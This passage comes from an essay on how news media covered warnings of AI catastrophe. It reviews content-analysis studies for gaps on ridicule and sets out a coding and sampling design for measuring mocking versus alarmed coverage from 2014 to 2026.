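Studies by Fast and Horvitz, Chuan and colleagues, Piper and Pearman, and Allaham and colleagues (two studies) have categories for fears, benefits, topics or morals, but none has a category for ridicule or irony. A sentiment score can't replace such a category, as three invented headlines show.

| Headline | Likely sentiment score | Attitude to the warning |
|---|---|---|
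| "Rogue AI could destroy humanity, and we are not ready" | Negative | Endorses it |
| "Hysterical doomers panic over robot nonsense" | Negative | Mocks it |
| "Relax, humans: your toaster still loves you" | Positive | Mocks it |

Sentiment analysis software would group the first two together and separate the two jokes. A more capable language model might detect the jokes, but only if a researcher asked it to.

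Lists of narratives have the same gap. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) describes four narratives about AI that Fabrizio Gilardi, who co-wrote the distraction experiments, and colleagues proposed: existential risk, immediate societal risks, a balance of the two, and effective accelerationism, the movement for developing technology faster. Anthis and colleagues analysed newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024, interviewed 57 AI professionals, and found that one of the main debates was whether to slow AI development down or speed it up. Ridicule can serve either side of that debate, since a critic may mock the worriers or the companies.

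These studies have no category for ridicule, so they cannot show whether the press became more or less mocking after 2014. The impression that ridicule gave way to alarm comes from headlines that people remembered.

### The four readings against the counts

Coverage might follow Downs's cycle, jump after events and fall back, rise in steps, or vary mainly between outlets. A dash in the table below means that the study cannot address that pattern.

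| Study | Downs's cycle | Jumps after events | Rise in steps | Tone varies by outlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Horvitz | – | Weakly against | Weak support | – |
| Chuan and colleagues | – | – | Weak support | – |
| Brennen and Nielsen | – | – | – | Support for topics only |
| Garvey and Maskal | – | – | – | – |
| Nguyen and Hekman | – | – | – | Indirect support |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | – | – | – | Some support |
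| Allaham and colleagues, 6 countries | – | – | – | Some support |
| Piper and Pearman | – | – | – | Support for regions |

Downs's cycle requires a decline in attention, but the studies with a long time span end before the burst of coverage in 2023. Fast and Horvitz's data stop in 2016 and Chuan and colleagues' in 2018. Attention to AI as a technology did fall in an earlier period. The share of *New York Times* articles that mentioned AI dropped after 1987, at the start of what disappointed investors and researchers called an AI winter, and reached its lowest point in 1995. But that drop happened because the machines did too little, whereas Downs described people growing tired of a problem that remained.

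Chuan and colleagues prefer another account in stages, in which coverage of a new issue passes through initial, scientific, human and political stages in turn. They thought AI news was starting to move into the human and political stages. Policy and politics appeared in 22.4 per cent of the articles they studied in 2016 and 37.3 per cent in 2018, and ethics rose from 8.1 per cent to 26.8 per cent between 2017 and 2018. This fits the later turn towards regulation, but the account has no stage in which interest fades, so it can't be used to predict whether that will happen.

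Testing for jumps after events requires weekly or monthly figures. Horváthová's weekly count of British articles covers only six months and ends at its peak. Fast and Horvitz report yearly shares, and the higher level in their last years is a little hard to reconcile with coverage that always returns to its starting level. That higher level and the record for threat stories in 2018 are better evidence for a rise in steps, but both results are weak because they rest on so few articles.

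The KU Leuven researchers Hannes Cools, Baldwin Van Gorp and Michael Opgenhaffen studied AI coverage in American newspapers from 1985 to 2020. Piper and Pearman summarise their result as a shift between a utopian "helping hand" frame and a dystopian "Frankenstein" frame. Donella Meadows expected reporters to swing in this way. The swings don't show whether newspapers ridiculed the danger or just ran more stories about products when they moved away from the Frankenstein frame.

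The idea that tone varies by outlet has the most support, partly because it is the easiest to test: researchers can compare outlets in a single period, but need many years of coverage to see a cycle. The Oxford Internet Institute reported that in 2018 British right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination and privacy. In the 27-country study seven years later, right-biased outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-biased ones, but by only 2.3 percentage points. The difference between regions in Piper and Pearman's study is much larger.

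None of these studies compares outlets on ridicule. They show that outlets write about different dangers and take different tones toward AI, so outlets probably also differ in how often they mock catastrophe. All of them may still have become more alarmed at the same time after 2023, which would add a change over time to the differences between outlets. The four readings can all be partly true, so the useful question is how much of the variation each one explains.

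### A study that would settle the matter

A better study would use one sample from January 2014 to December 2026 and one codebook. The researchers would choose the outlets in advance and include quality newspapers, tabloids, news agencies, technology sites, and transcripts of television and radio news. They would get the texts from licensed archives, to avoid losing most of the articles behind paywalls, and save the pictures and headlines as readers first saw them. They would also include the quiet weeks between famous episodes.

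For each story that mentions AI catastrophe, coders would apply the four tone categories separately to the headline, the picture and the text. They would also record whose voice expressed the tone, who the messenger was, and whether the story explained why a system might act against people. Hiding the date and the outlet's name would reduce bias, because coders who expect coverage from 2014 to be sillier than coverage from 2026 may code it that way.

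Researchers need a large sample of AI stories because few of them concern catastrophe. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in ridicule from 20 per cent of catastrophe stories in one period to 10 per cent in another, they would need about 200 such stories from each period. If 2.8 per cent of AI stories concern existential risk, as in the 27-country study, they would have to search more than 7,000 AI stories to find 200. A random sample of 399 would contain about 11. With 200 stories for every quarter from 2014 to 2026, they would need about 10,400 stories on catastrophe. The early years may not have that many, so researchers would have to code every story they found and accept wider margins of error.

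Software would have to do much of the work, and its errors can create false trends. Imagine that 10 per cent of stories really ridicule the danger, and that the software catches 80 per cent of those but also flags 5 per cent of the others by mistake. It will report 12.5 per cent. If researchers know both error rates from a sample that people have coded, they can recover the true share:

true share = (reported share − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

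The corrected share here is (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 0.10. But if journalists then start using "doomer" as an ordinary description, and the software wrongly flags 10 per cent of stories without ridicule instead of 5, it will report 17 per cent even though ridicule has not increased. The researchers would therefore need people to code a fresh sample every year or two, and would have to publish the error rates for ridicule itself, not just an average across categories.

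Content analyses should report shares as well as counts, so that quiet weeks in different years can be compared. If coverage of catastrophe rose in steps, for example, its share of AI news in quiet weeks would be larger in 2025 than in 2019, and larger again in late 2026. If ridicule ranges from 5 to 40 per cent between outlets in the same year, but only from 15 to 25 per cent between years, it depends more on the outlet than on the year.

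Researchers could start with existing material. Piper and Pearman have released their 12,924 articles with annotations, and the software in the 27-country study picked out about 1,180 articles on existential risk. At five minutes an article, one person could code those 1,180 or so for ridicule in about 100 hours, and a second coder could check a fifth of them in another 20.
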